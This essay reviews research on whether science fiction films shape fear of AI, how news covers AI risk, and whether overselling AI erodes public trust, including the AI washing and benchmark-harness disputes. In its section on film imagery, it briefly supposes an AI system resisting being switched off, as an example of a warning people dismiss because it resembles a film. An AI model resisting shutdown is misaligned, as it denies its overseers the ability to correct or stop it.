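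About half of respondents (624) ticked "replace human jobs" as something AI could do, 532 ticked surveillance, and 228 (19%) ticked "take over the world". Only 87 thought AI could feel emotion. Respondents could choose more than one source for their information about AI, and 560 chose entertainment, 572 the news and 475 social sources.

People who got information from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world, at least not by a statistically significant margin. They were more likely to believe that it could replace jobs or carry out surveillance, but so were people who got information from the news. One possible explanation is that people who selected more information sources also selected more beliefs about AI.

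Viewers also found the AI in some films and shows more realistic than in others. More people called the AI in *The Terminator* unrealistic (49%) than realistic (35%), and *The Matrix* rated even lower for realism. *Black Mirror* (57%), *Her* (54%) and *I, Robot* (51%) had the highest ratings. *I, Robot* features a robot revolt, so people weren't rejecting every story about AI turning on humans.

Nader and colleagues found stronger links when they compared people who thought entertainment portrayed AI realistically with people who disagreed. The percentages below come from the counts in their paper.

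| Belief | Among people who find screen AI realistic | Among people who find it unrealistic | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% | 1.3 |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% | 0.5 |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% | 0.6 |
| "I could have an emotional relationship with an AI" | 42% | 15% | 4.0 |
| Optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% | 2.8 |

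The last two rows leave out people who gave a neutral answer to the question about relationships or optimism.

In this survey, the people who trusted films most were also the most hopeful about AI, the opposite of what we would expect if films mainly taught fear. They were also much more willing to imagine loving a machine, and less likely to believe in job losses and surveillance from AI. Nader and colleagues suggest that the news covers those two subjects more than films do.

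### How big is the takeover result?

The first row of the table is the closest to the fear of unrestrained AI, but the paper makes the result look stronger than it is. Of the 455 people who found screen AI realistic, 108 (24%) believed that AI could take over the world, compared with 33 (19%) of the 175 who found it unrealistic, a gap of five percentage points.

Dividing the first share by the second gives 1.26, so people who found screen AI realistic were about a quarter more likely to believe in a takeover. An odds ratio instead compares the odds of a belief, which are the number of people who hold it divided by the number who don't. The odds are 108 to 347, or 0.31, in the first group and 33 to 142, or 0.23, in the second. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.34.

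Nader and colleagues describe this as "1.3 times more likely", which treats odds as if they were probabilities. The mistake matters little here, since the odds ratio and the ratio of probabilities both round to 1.3, but when a belief is common the odds ratio exaggerates the difference. In the row on relationships, 153 of 361 people who found screen AI realistic could imagine an emotional relationship with an AI, compared with 23 of 149 who found it unrealistic. The first group was therefore about 2.7 times as likely to imagine one, but Nader and colleagues use the odds ratio and describe that group as "nearly 4 times more likely" to do so.

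The p-value for the takeover row is a bigger problem. The paper prints 0.005, but a standard chi-square test on the four counts gives about 0.19. This means that if the two groups didn't really differ, a gap at least this large would still turn up by chance in roughly one survey in five. Researchers usually call a result significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. The data are compatible with a difference anywhere from two points in the opposite direction to twelve points in this direction.

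The printed figure may come from a test that included people who neither agreed nor disagreed that screen AI is realistic. If all the remaining 592 respondents were in that group, 87 of them, or 15%, believed in a takeover. A test on all three groups gives a p-value of about 0.001, which is significant but still doesn't match the printed figure. That result would also mostly reflect how rarely the undecided group believed in a takeover, which isn't the paper's finding. The four counts alone don't support the claim that people who find screen AI realistic are more likely to expect a takeover.

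Even a larger gap would be hard to interpret, because calling *The Terminator* realistic is close to saying that AI could take over the world. A link between the two answers may show only that people answer consistently.

### Fans choose their films

None of these surveys can show that films cause fear, because the respondents chose what to watch. People who already worry about machines may be drawn to films that take the worry seriously, which would produce a link between viewing and fear even if the films had no effect.

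The same problem can hide a real effect. Science fiction also attracts people who love technology, and they probably start out less afraid of AI than average. Even if years of robot films make them somewhat more nervous, they could still be less afraid than people who never watch the genre, and a survey would then link science fiction to support for AI. The conflicting results might therefore come partly from differences in who was watching.

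Researchers try to rule out other explanations by comparing people who are alike in other ways, such as age, sex and education. This only accounts for differences they have measured. Liang and Lee, for instance, adjusted for demographics, but that would not account for some people being more anxious than others of the same age.

Age differences in fear of AI are easy to misinterpret. Pintér describes an Italian survey by Laura Sartori and Giulia Bocca, published in 2023, in which people born between 1997 and 2003 were much more afraid of AI than older people. Sartori and Bocca thought this was partly because the young had grown up with dark series such as *Black Mirror* and *Westworld*. But in the survey by Nader and colleagues, younger Americans were more optimistic about AI than older ones, even though they could watch the same programmes. Young people also differ from older people in many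 other ways, including how long they expect to compete with AI for work.

The films' effect is also hard to measure because most people have seen some of them. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of people had seen none of the listed AI films, which included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Comparing heavy viewers with light viewers can show only the effect of watching more. If films had given everyone the same idea of a killer robot, including people who know *The Terminator* only by reputation, the comparison would not detect it.

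### Why not ask people whether films influenced them?

Asking people directly whether science fiction has affected their views seems to avoid the problem of comparison. *Shaping Machines in Our Image* (Negi, Negi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 151 students at the Central University of Jammu in India in March 2025. Of these, 67.5% agreed or strongly agreed that science fiction films had significantly affected their views of AI, and only about 5% disagreed.

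To answer accurately, however, students would have to know what they would think of AI if they had never seen the films, which nobody can observe. They can remember a film about a robot much more easily than a hundred passing remarks by friends and teachers, so they may credit the film with a belief that came from elsewhere. Or they may overlook a film's influence, because cultivation is supposed to happen without people noticing. The questionnaire was also plainly about science fiction and AI, which may have encouraged students to see a connection.

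The answer doesn't show how the films changed anyone's views either. Many of the students may have meant that films made them more interested in AI. The same students leaned slightly towards disagreeing that science fiction films create fear among the public (an average of 2.64, where 5 seems to have meant strong agreement). They agreed more that such films help people understand and adopt AI (3.62). Their concern about AI escaping human control averaged 2.82 out of 5, well below their concern about its unethical use (3.57).

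Negi and colleagues call films "a primary influence" in their summary, which is a stronger claim than the question they asked can support. They report no test of whether students who watched more science fiction were more afraid, although they asked about both. The sample would have limited such a test anyway. Fewer than a quarter of the students invited took part, two thirds of those who did were studying computing, and 14% never watched science fiction.

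### What experiments can add

In a randomised experiment, researchers decide by chance what each person watches. The groups should then start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference between them probably comes from what they watched.

Appel, a German psychologist, and his co-authors showed some participants a whole film with a humanoid robot in a main role and showed others a different film. Those who saw the robot film understood humanoid robots more clearly afterwards, which was associated with a stronger sense of connection to such robots. The researchers argue that science fiction can give meaning to technology that would otherwise be unsettling. One film can't represent a genre, but the result shows that a story about a robot can have effects other than fear.

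Pintér describes an experiment by Ardra Kumar and S. Rukmini, published in 2024, in which 128 engineering students watched science fiction films and read an article about interaction between humans and robots. Afterwards, nearly half thought that a technological takeover was realistic. But as Pintér points out, the research doesn't show what the students believed beforehand. The films might therefore have raised that share, lowered it or left it unchanged.

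James Bingaman and colleagues (2021) described AI to people either as social progress or as a Pandora's box, with accompanying pictures that sometimes came from films. Pintér reports that the presentation affected support for AI, and suggests that films could therefore have a large influence on whether the public accepts it. But results from a short text with a picture may not apply to a film, which lasts two hours, has characters, and rarely tells its audience outright what to think about AI policy.

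Experiments on other subjects suggest that dark stories can have unexpected effects. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments with dystopian fiction, which is set in a society much worse than our own. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The experiments found no evidence that the stories reduced people's trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it, though many would have expected them to. A film about a murderous computer might also affect viewers' attitudes to companies or governments more than their fear of computers.

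A good test of whether films make viewers more afraid of AI would randomly assign people to watch a film with a hostile AI, one with a friendly AI or an equally exciting one with no AI. Researchers would measure their fear of AI before the film, just after it and again months later. The film with no AI would help researchers distinguish a change of mind about AI from the ordinary tension of a thriller, and the last measurement would show whether the change lasted.

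Such a test would suit narrative transportation, which can happen in one evening. Cultivation is harder to test because it takes years, and researchers can't control what people watch for that long. The nearest substitute is to follow the same people over time and see whether changes in viewing come before changes in fear, though this wouldn't rule out every other cause.

### Two reviews that disagree

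*The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy* (Duan, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh, 2024) reviews nine studies published between 2011 and 2023. It concludes that hostile portrayals significantly increase fear of AI and slow its acceptance, especially among young people.

Their choice of studies makes that conclusion less persuasive. They searched for phrases such as "Consequences of Negative Stereotypes" and accepted only work on how negative stereotypes influence attitudes to AI. This search probably favours researchers who already suspected harm, and it could easily miss evidence that science fiction viewers support new technology. Nine studies are also a small basis for a claim about cause, particularly if most used surveys with the problems described above.

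Pintér reviewed a wider range of English-language research, published up to 2025, as groundwork for an interview study on science fiction, AI and robotics. He concludes that science fiction gives people a shared frame of reference for thinking about AI and robots, but that its effect on the public depends heavily on context. People often use examples from films critically or ironically, and the news, conversation, culture and age all affect how they interpret them. He found few experiments that directly measured whether watching science fiction changes attitudes, and little research that followed viewers over the long term.

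His conclusion fits the evidence better, mainly because it is a weaker claim. Liang and Lee's survey is a good reason to take the link between science fiction and fear seriously, but the results of Brewer and colleagues and of Nader and colleagues make a strong, general effect unlikely. A smaller effect, or one limited to certain films and certain viewers, is still quite possible.

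## What do films do to people who do not believe them?

Most surveys on film viewing and fear of AI measure whether people's beliefs or feelings about AI change. A film may also affect people who don't believe it, because it gives them something to picture. Few adults expect an alien invasion, but most could describe one, with spaceships over the capital and an army that can't stop them.

Imagination, in this sense, is what a person can picture, and expectation is what they think is likely. People can also expect things they can't picture. Someone may be confident that medicine will improve over the next fifty years without being able to describe a single new treatment. Polls that ask whether AI will do more harm than good measure what people expect, but not whether they can picture the good it might do.

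### Sixty interviews in Budapest

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied a technical subject or worked in IT. Half of the interviews took place between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT, and half between October 2024 and February 2025. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a bad and a good distant future with AI and robots, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student thought would really happen.

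Only 15 of the 60 students said they liked science fiction, yet 50 brought it up without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight still drew on it. The seven may still be right about themselves, since a student may mention *The Matrix* simply because the interviewer is sure to know it.

Few students took the films at face value. Two called science fiction highly realistic and six called it entirely unrealistic, while most thought it exaggerated real problems. Several pointed out that a film needs conflict to attract an audience. One student had decided that the future would not be like *The Matrix* or *Blade Runner*, but said they were still the first things she thought of when the conversation began.

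These counts cover only 60 students and can't be used to estimate percentages for any wider population. The students were young, educated and living in a capital city, and other research suggests that such people may be less afraid of AI than average. Older or less educated viewers might be less detached from what they watch. The Hungarian setting probably matters less than it seems to, since the science fiction these students knew was mostly from Hollywood and none mentioned a Hungarian work.

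### The imagination gap

The students described bad futures far more easily than good ones, a difference Vicsek and Pinter call the imagination gap. One student, when asked for a very negative future, described a world in flames, a civil war between humans and robots, a machine dictatorship and survivors in small settlements. He thought this picture probably came from a film whose title he couldn't remember. Another student, when asked for a positive future, said healthcare and education would be much better and every country would be safer.

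Other students gave more detail about the good future, but they mostly extended what already exists. They imagined mostly household changes, such as robots that wash the dishes and houses that obey spoken commands. Their bad futures changed the whole of society.

More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. Some said the opposite, but Vicsek and Pinter suspect this was partly wishful thinking. One student found the good future easier to imagine because he wanted it to happen.

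Vicsek and Pinter's explanation is that science fiction supplies ready-made plots for disaster but very few for success. Only a few students mentioned a film as a model of a good future, and their choices included *Elysium* (2013), in which the rich live in comfort on a space station while everyone else stays on a ruined Earth. Some students borrowed from the pleasant opening scenes of films, before the trouble starts.

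This explanation is plausible, but the interviews can't confirm it. Disaster may be easier to describe on any subject, because one event can ruin a city, while a good society needs many things to go right. A fair test would also ask people to describe good and bad futures for something films rarely cover, such as farming. If the gap in detail between the two were just as wide there, science fiction could hardly be the main cause.

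Vicsek and Pinter think the gap has political consequences, whatever its cause. People who can't describe a good future with AI will find it hard to demand one, so public debate may concentrate on preventing harm. They suggest backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there. Scientific American reports on another attempt to supply the missing stories, a contest supported by the Future of Life Institute for television scripts in which AI is fair and useful. One winning script is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally and a rare murder shocks the residents.

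### Films that people know without seeing them

About a third of the students used a film as shorthand. One student, asked about a distant negative future, answered "Like the Matrix!" and expected the interviewer to fill in the rest. Shorthand saves time, but it can hide disagreement. One person may mention *The Matrix* to mean that machines will enslave us, and another to mean that we will no longer know what is real.

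Some students knew the plots without having watched the films. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. Another never watched science fiction and had picked up the idea of a machine takeover from other people and from internet jokes. Their answers suggest that surveys comparing heavy viewers with light ones miss part of the films' influence.

Many students dealt with frightening scenarios by placing them 100 or 200 years in the future. This let them accept that a danger might be real without worrying about it now. A few found the films' gloom so excessive that they became more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter call this a boomerang effect.

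Personal experience mattered more in the second round of interviews. In the first round, in 2021 and 2022, several students had used nothing more advanced than Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and didn't regard it as real AI. By the second, in 2024 and 2025, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They relied less on films and talked more about false information, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. The earlier students often assumed that AI could not produce real art, but this belief had largely disappeared by the second round.

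Some students thought using AI showed how exaggerated the films were, while others wondered what would come next if a chatbot could already talk so fluently. The two rounds of interviews involved different students, and the news about AI had changed as much as the products, so the interviews can't separate the effect of using ChatGPT from the effect of hearing about it.

### The Terminator in the newspaper

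People who never watch science fiction can also see its images in the news, such as the Terminator pictures in early articles about the Future of Life Institute. The institute's Emilia Javorsky told Scientific American that people imagine a powerful AI with a "Machiavellian soul", although real systems are not malevolent. The Terminator image therefore misrepresents the institute's warning, which isn't about malicious machines.

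*Robots and Code*, a case study of German quality newspapers and magazines, describes a similar habit of illustrating real technology with robots and androids, particularly in articles about the dangers of AI. But these pictures do not represent AI coverage as a whole well. Meinungsmonitor Künstliche Intelligenz's *Everything, but hardly any science fiction* (2022) sorted 4,968 German news articles from 2018 to 2021 into 25 topics, and most of the coverage was about subjects such as business, research and politics.

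The longest record of this kind covers the *New York Times* from 1986 to 2016. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million of its articles and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three online workers per paragraph to rate how optimistic it was about AI and mark any specific hopes or fears in it.

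Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. But the share of AI articles that mentioned a loss of control over AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. This rise is based on only 231 mentions in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz also counted a fear as present if just one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on another fear, military use of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it.

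Their results don't settle whether fiction drove the rise. AI articles were most strongly linked to the newspaper's keyword "science fiction" in the early 1990s, well before the worry about control became common. But the share of AI articles that discussed AI in fiction also grew over the thirty years. Fast and Horvitz used Skynet and the film *Ex Machina* (2014) as examples when they defined loss of control, so their count may include remarks about films as well as serious warnings.

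Their study ends six years before ChatGPT was released. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, cover a more recent period, though they use different methods and newspapers. They used two AI models to identify the tone and implied lesson of 8,924 articles about AI, published by 12 English-language news organisations between January 2022 and September 2024. They added 4,000 articles on other subjects for comparison.

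North American coverage of AI was the most negative. An article there had an estimated 33% chance of being negative, compared with 13% to 15% in China, India and the Middle East. But North American articles on other subjects were even more likely to be negative, at 41%, so the region's negative AI coverage may mainly reflect how negative its news is in general.

North American articles on AI were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson, a gap that fell to 5 points once Piper and Pearman allowed for tone. This adjustment may remove too much, since a warning about AI makes an article sound negative. The words that most distinguished North American coverage included "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", which suggest bad companies more than the rebellious machines of *The Terminator*.

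Findings on the general tone of news coverage also conflict. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive and focused on the economy. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, which found that only 13% were about positive uses of AI. Both findings may be accurate, because editors write headlines to attract attention and the British sample comes from the first months of excitement over ChatGPT.

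### Do film images distract people or reassure them?

Critics make two opposite complaints about these images. One is that they distract people from harm that AI already does. Someone thinking about killer robots may pay less attention to software that unfairly rejects job applicants. Some scholars add that the images hide who is responsible. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) cites an argument by Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio that debates about AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with that of the people behind them.

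Vicsek and Pinter see some support for the first complaint in their interviews. The bad futures the students described were mostly about conscious machines and the collapse of civilisation. The students paid little attention to present problems such as biased software, especially before ChatGPT. But the interviewers had asked for a very negative distant future, and few people would describe a faulty recruitment program in reply, so the answers are weak evidence of what the students cared about in daily life.

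Journalists, at least, don't seem distracted by speculative futures. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used an AI model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from news articles in 27 countries. Of the six categories they used, risks to society came first and existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied 208 articles published in three leading American newspapers in the year to June 2022 and found more emphasis on current uses than on speculative futures.

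Still, counting articles can't rule out distraction, because a reader may remember one article about human extinction for longer than ten about biased software. Researchers would get better evidence by showing people stories about a machine takeover and measuring whether they then cared less about present harms.

The other complaint is that film images make serious warnings easy to dismiss. If a researcher warns that an AI system might resist being switched off, a listener who thinks of HAL may smile and stop listening, although the warning doesn't depend on the film. A danger's resemblance to a film is not evidence for or against its being real.

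In 2010 Jenny Kitzinger, who studied British attitudes to biotechnology, criticised the "sci-fi alibi", in which people explain away public concern as a fear learned from science fiction. In her research, most people didn't treat films as a simple guide to the future, so blaming films was a way to avoid answering their concerns. The same objection applies to anyone who attributes all fear of AI to *The Terminator*.

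Vicsek and Pinter raise the possibility that people dismiss real concerns about AI because they sound like film plots, but they didn't measure how often this happens. Their best evidence is that students tended to place the danger a century or two away. This tendency also shows how both complaints could be partly right. A film can make a rogue machine the first danger people think of and also make it seem too remote to act on. People who worry about present harms and people who worry about unrestrained AI therefore both have reason to want newspapers to leave the Terminator out of their coverage of AI.

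### Did *Mission: Impossible* worry President Biden?

In 2023 a film reportedly affected Joe Biden, who as American president had the power to act on his fears. On 30 October he signed an executive order on AI that required leading developers to share safety test results with the government and called for labels on AI-generated content. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David, the presidential retreat. In the film's opening minutes the villain, a rogue AI called the Entity, sinks a submarine and kills the crew. The Entity returns in the 2025 sequel.

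The source was Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who watched the film with Biden. Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

Other outlets made the claim stronger. Fortune (2023) wrote two days later that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. The A.V. Club went further with the headline *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission: Impossible—Dead Reckoning*. Both relied on the same remark by Reed, which implies that Biden was worried before he saw the film.

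The timing also counts against the stronger versions. Biden discussed AI with civil society groups in San Francisco in June 2023, a month before the film opened in American cinemas. Boak and O'Brien describe months of meetings with scientists, executives and advisers, as well as pressure from labour and civil rights groups over harms AI was already causing. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a voice from a three-second recording. They report that the prospect of such fakes led him to make labelling a priority.

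## Can overselling AI make people trust it less?

Hype means claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence, made to win attention, customers or money. Companies that sell AI have reasons to make such claims. People often explain public distrust by saying that the public has heard too many of these claims and seen too many fail. This explanation has three steps, and each needs its own evidence.

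1. A claim raises expectations. A company says its assistant handles email as well as a secretary, and a customer expects it to. To test this, researchers would show people different claims about the same product, chosen at random, and ask what they expected before they used it.
2. The product falls short. The assistant sends a client a rude reply, and the customer notices. Researchers would let everyone use the same product and check whether those who had heard the bigger claim rated it lower. Without that comparison, they would learn only that people dislike bad products.
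3. The customer discounts later claims, either from that company or from the whole industry. Researchers would show the same people a new claim, from the original company or a different one, and measure how far they believed it.

No published experiment seems to follow people through all three steps, but several test one or two of them. The history of AI offers a rough parallel to the whole sequence.

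### The AI winters

In July 1958 the US Navy presented the perceptron, an early system that learned from examples. Its designer, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, showed a computer learning to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons could not learn some basic patterns, and funding for this line of research largely ended.

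In 1973, Britain's Science Research Council published a report on AI by the mathematician James Lighthill. He concluded that the field had not produced the major results its researchers had promised, partly because methods that worked on small puzzles failed when the number of possibilities grew. The government then ended its support for AI research at most British universities.

In the early 1980s companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to tasks such as choosing the right parts for a computer order. Some of the systems saved money, but they were expensive to update and failed in cases that the rules didn't cover. The market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, and interest in expert systems faded soon after. Researchers call such periods of lost funding AI winters.

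The funders behaved much as the three steps predict. They even discounted the whole field, and some researchers began to avoid the term "artificial intelligence" for their work. But losing funders' confidence is different from losing the public's. A research council funds work on the basis of specific promises and can check whether scientists kept them, whereas most people in 1973 had never used an AI product that could have disappointed them.

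### An ordinary mouse with an "AI" label

Raising expectations seems easy. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) asked 28 students to click on targets in three rounds, using an ordinary office mouse that worked the same way each time. The students did one round with no supposed help, one believing that AI was predicting and smoothing their movements, and one believing that AI was adjusting the mouse to their pulse and sweat, which a sensor under the left hand was supposedly measuring.

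Before each round, the students rated how well they expected to do compared with the other set-ups, from 1 (worse) to 7 (better). The average was 3.6 for the plain mouse and about 5.6 for each "AI" version. Their speed hardly changed, and they missed 8% to 9% of the targets in every round. They also found each round about equally demanding.

The study's design may partly explain why expectations rose so much. The supervisor read out a technical description of each version, and the question invited a comparison, so students had an obvious hint to score the "AI" mouse higher than the plain one.

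The study did not detect any disappointment, however. No student suspected a trick, and many described the mouse with "predictive AI" as smoother or faster. The version with the sensor did get a lower average score for ease of use, 73 out of 100 compared with 83 for the plain mouse. Von Felten and colleagues see this as a hint that inflated expectations could eventually damage trust. But the difference was not statistically significant in the test that suited their data, and the annoyance of having to keep one hand still on a sensor could also explain it.

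### Disappointment requires noticing the mistakes

Customers don't lose trust in a product's maker if they don't notice the product failing. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied when people notice such failures. Participants answered 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of a particular answer. The chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others.

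When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned which chatbot to believe. The accurate chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. When they didn't see the answers, the inaccurate chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time, and the accurate one did no better. Participants relied heavily on the chatbots from the start, and did so less only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

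Hype can create only limited distrust through use if people don't notice the AI's mistakes. A customer soon notices when a navigation app sends them to the wrong street, but may never learn that a chatbot misread a contract. Jones and colleagues did not vary what people heard about the chatbot beforehand, so their experiments can't show whether overselling it would have made its mistakes more damaging.

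The best evidence that overselling AI might make people trust it less predates ChatGPT. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) had 260 people plan a holiday with what they thought was an AI agent. The researchers described the agent using metaphors that suggested either great competence, such as a shrewd executive, or little, such as a toddler. A hidden human wrote the replies without knowing which description the participant had been given.

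People who expected the agent to be less competent found it easier to use and were more willing to use it again, although the service was equally good. In a second study, people's willingness to adopt the agent fell quickly as it was described as more competent. This matches contrast theory, the idea in psychology that people judge an experience by how far it differs from what they expected.

But in another study, people choosing which agent to try preferred those that sounded competent. A company that exaggerates may therefore gain customers and later disappoint them, which helps explain why exaggeration continues even if it does harm.

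Positive expectations can also make people like a system more. Khadpe and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated an interactive system higher after reading a positive review of it. In their own experiment, people who expected a friendly agent liked it more. A claim may improve the experience when the quality it describes is hard to judge, such as friendliness or the smoothness of a computer mouse, and spoil it when the failures are obvious. Even where overselling backfired, participants were judging one agent after one conversation, so it is unknown whether they would have believed the next company's claims less.

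### Do people avoid products labelled "AI"?

If years of hype had made people distrust the whole industry, the word "AI" might put them off a product they had never tried. Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024) tested the label in six experiments. According to Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions*, more than 1,000 American adults took part. In one experiment, two groups read descriptions of a smart television that were identical except that one included the term "artificial intelligence". The group that saw the term was less likely to say they would buy the television.

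The result held across eight categories of products and services, and was stronger for those that people consider risky, such as medical devices and financial services. People who saw the label also reported less emotional trust, which seemed to explain their reluctance to buy. Rogelberg's *‘Why do I need AI in my coffee maker?’* (2024), an article in Fortune, describes a comparison between the terms "AI-powered" and "high tech" among about 200 people. This may be only one of the six experiments.

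The random assignment makes it likely that the label caused the difference. But the experiments measured questionnaire answers rather than purchases, and they did not vary how much hype people had heard before. Someone might avoid an "AI" television because earlier gadgets had let them down, because they worried about privacy, or because they didn't want to pay for a feature they would never use.

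A much larger body of research suggests that resistance to AI is fairly weak and was fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people. The average effect was −0.21, meaning that people responded to AI about a fifth of a standard deviation less favourably than to the alternative. If we picked one person who had judged AI and one who had judged the alternative, the second would be more favourable about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference.

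Resistance to AI was weaker in more realistic studies, and in the most recent studies it was close to zero when people judged how well AI performed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that hype steadily reduces people's belief in the technology, because AI companies' claims hardly became more modest over those years.

The two findings don't directly contradict each other, however. Most of the experiments that Zehnle and colleagues combined compared AI with a human expert, while Cicek, Gursoy and Lu compared two descriptions of the same product. A person may accept that AI reads scans as well as a doctor and still see no reason to put it in a vacuum cleaner. The combined experiments also end in 2023, so they don't cover responses to the many AI products that followed.

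### AI washing and the "robot lawyer"

AI washing is marketing that exaggerates or misrepresents a product's use of AI. The term is modelled on greenwashing, which does the same for environmental benefits. Von Felten and colleagues give the example of computer mice sold as "AI-assisted" that merely have a button that opens a chatbot. Funders once discounted the whole field of AI, but mentioning it may now help companies raise money. In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) cite research suggesting that start-ups that mention AI attract 15% to 50% more investment than those that don't.

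DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of deceiving customers, saying it had never tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled without admitting liability, and the FTC made the settlement order final in February 2025. The order required the company to pay $193,000, warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits, and stop claiming without evidence that the service could replace a professional.

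DoNotPay did use software to produce legal documents, so the FTC objected to its claims about quality. Claiming to use AI when a company doesn't is also AI washing. The case required proof only that the advertising was likely to mislead customers, not that they had lost trust in AI.

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla tested how people react when they learn of such a deception. They asked 401 American adults to imagine a health insurer that said it either did or did not use AI. In every version, the insurer paid less than the customer had expected, and the customer discovered whether AI had really calculated the payment. The table shows the participants' average answers on scales from 1 to 7.

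| What the insurer said | What it did | Attitude to the insurer | Willingness to renew | Sense of betrayal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used AI | Used AI | 2.49 | 2.04 | 5.06 |
| Used AI | Did not use AI | 2.44 | 2.22 | 5.20 |
| Did not use AI | Used AI | 2.12 | 1.95 | 5.51 |
| Did not use AI | Did not use AI | 3.39 | 3.06 | 4.37 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla conclude that hiding AI damages a company and that falsely boasting about it has no effect. The second conclusion rests on comparing an insurer that falsely claimed to use AI with one that truthfully claimed to, and people disliked both about equally. But of the two insurers that used no AI, the one that lied scored almost a full point lower on attitude (2.44 against 3.39). Judging by the margins of error in their other comparisons, that gap is far too large to be chance.

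The false claim may therefore have done harm, though some of the gap could come from a dislike of insurers that talk about AI. The experiment measured attitudes to one invented insurer, which falsely claimed to use AI but did not exaggerate what the AI could do. The paper's summary refers to AI washing eroding trust, but its questions covered attitudes, buying and betrayal, not whether people would believe another company.

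### The 99.9% score

It is often debatable whether a claim is exaggerated. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a model of the same name and stated that it "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. A model saturates a test when it scores so close to the maximum that the test can no longer show improvement.

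ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran the model with two different harnesses, as it explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it can use and remember. With the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra had to rely on whatever notes it chose to keep as it played, and its best score was 62.7%. The other harness used OpenAI's own methods for managing context, the information available to the model at each point. It preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. With that harness, Astra scored 99.9%.

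Astra benefited from the better memory. With OpenAI's methods, it scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best result on the standard harness. The difference is roughly like letting one exam candidate keep all their working and another only a page of notes.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for quoting the higher figure. ARC Prize had produced the score itself and called Astra's results a major milestone. The features are also available to any developer, so the result gives some indication of what a customer could build. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote to its announcement that it had changed two settings to match real use more closely. It had already argued for its set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), so it did not invent the argument for Astra's launch.

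The comparison with other models is harder to defend. OpenAI's table put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, an eightfold improvement rather than a nearly thirteenfold one. TNW admits that its own launch coverage repeated the misleading comparison.

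The word "saturates" is also accurate only under one set of conditions. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system able to learn any human skill as efficiently as a person, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness. Astra was more than 37 points short of that. ARC Prize added that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and noted that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most real-world problems.

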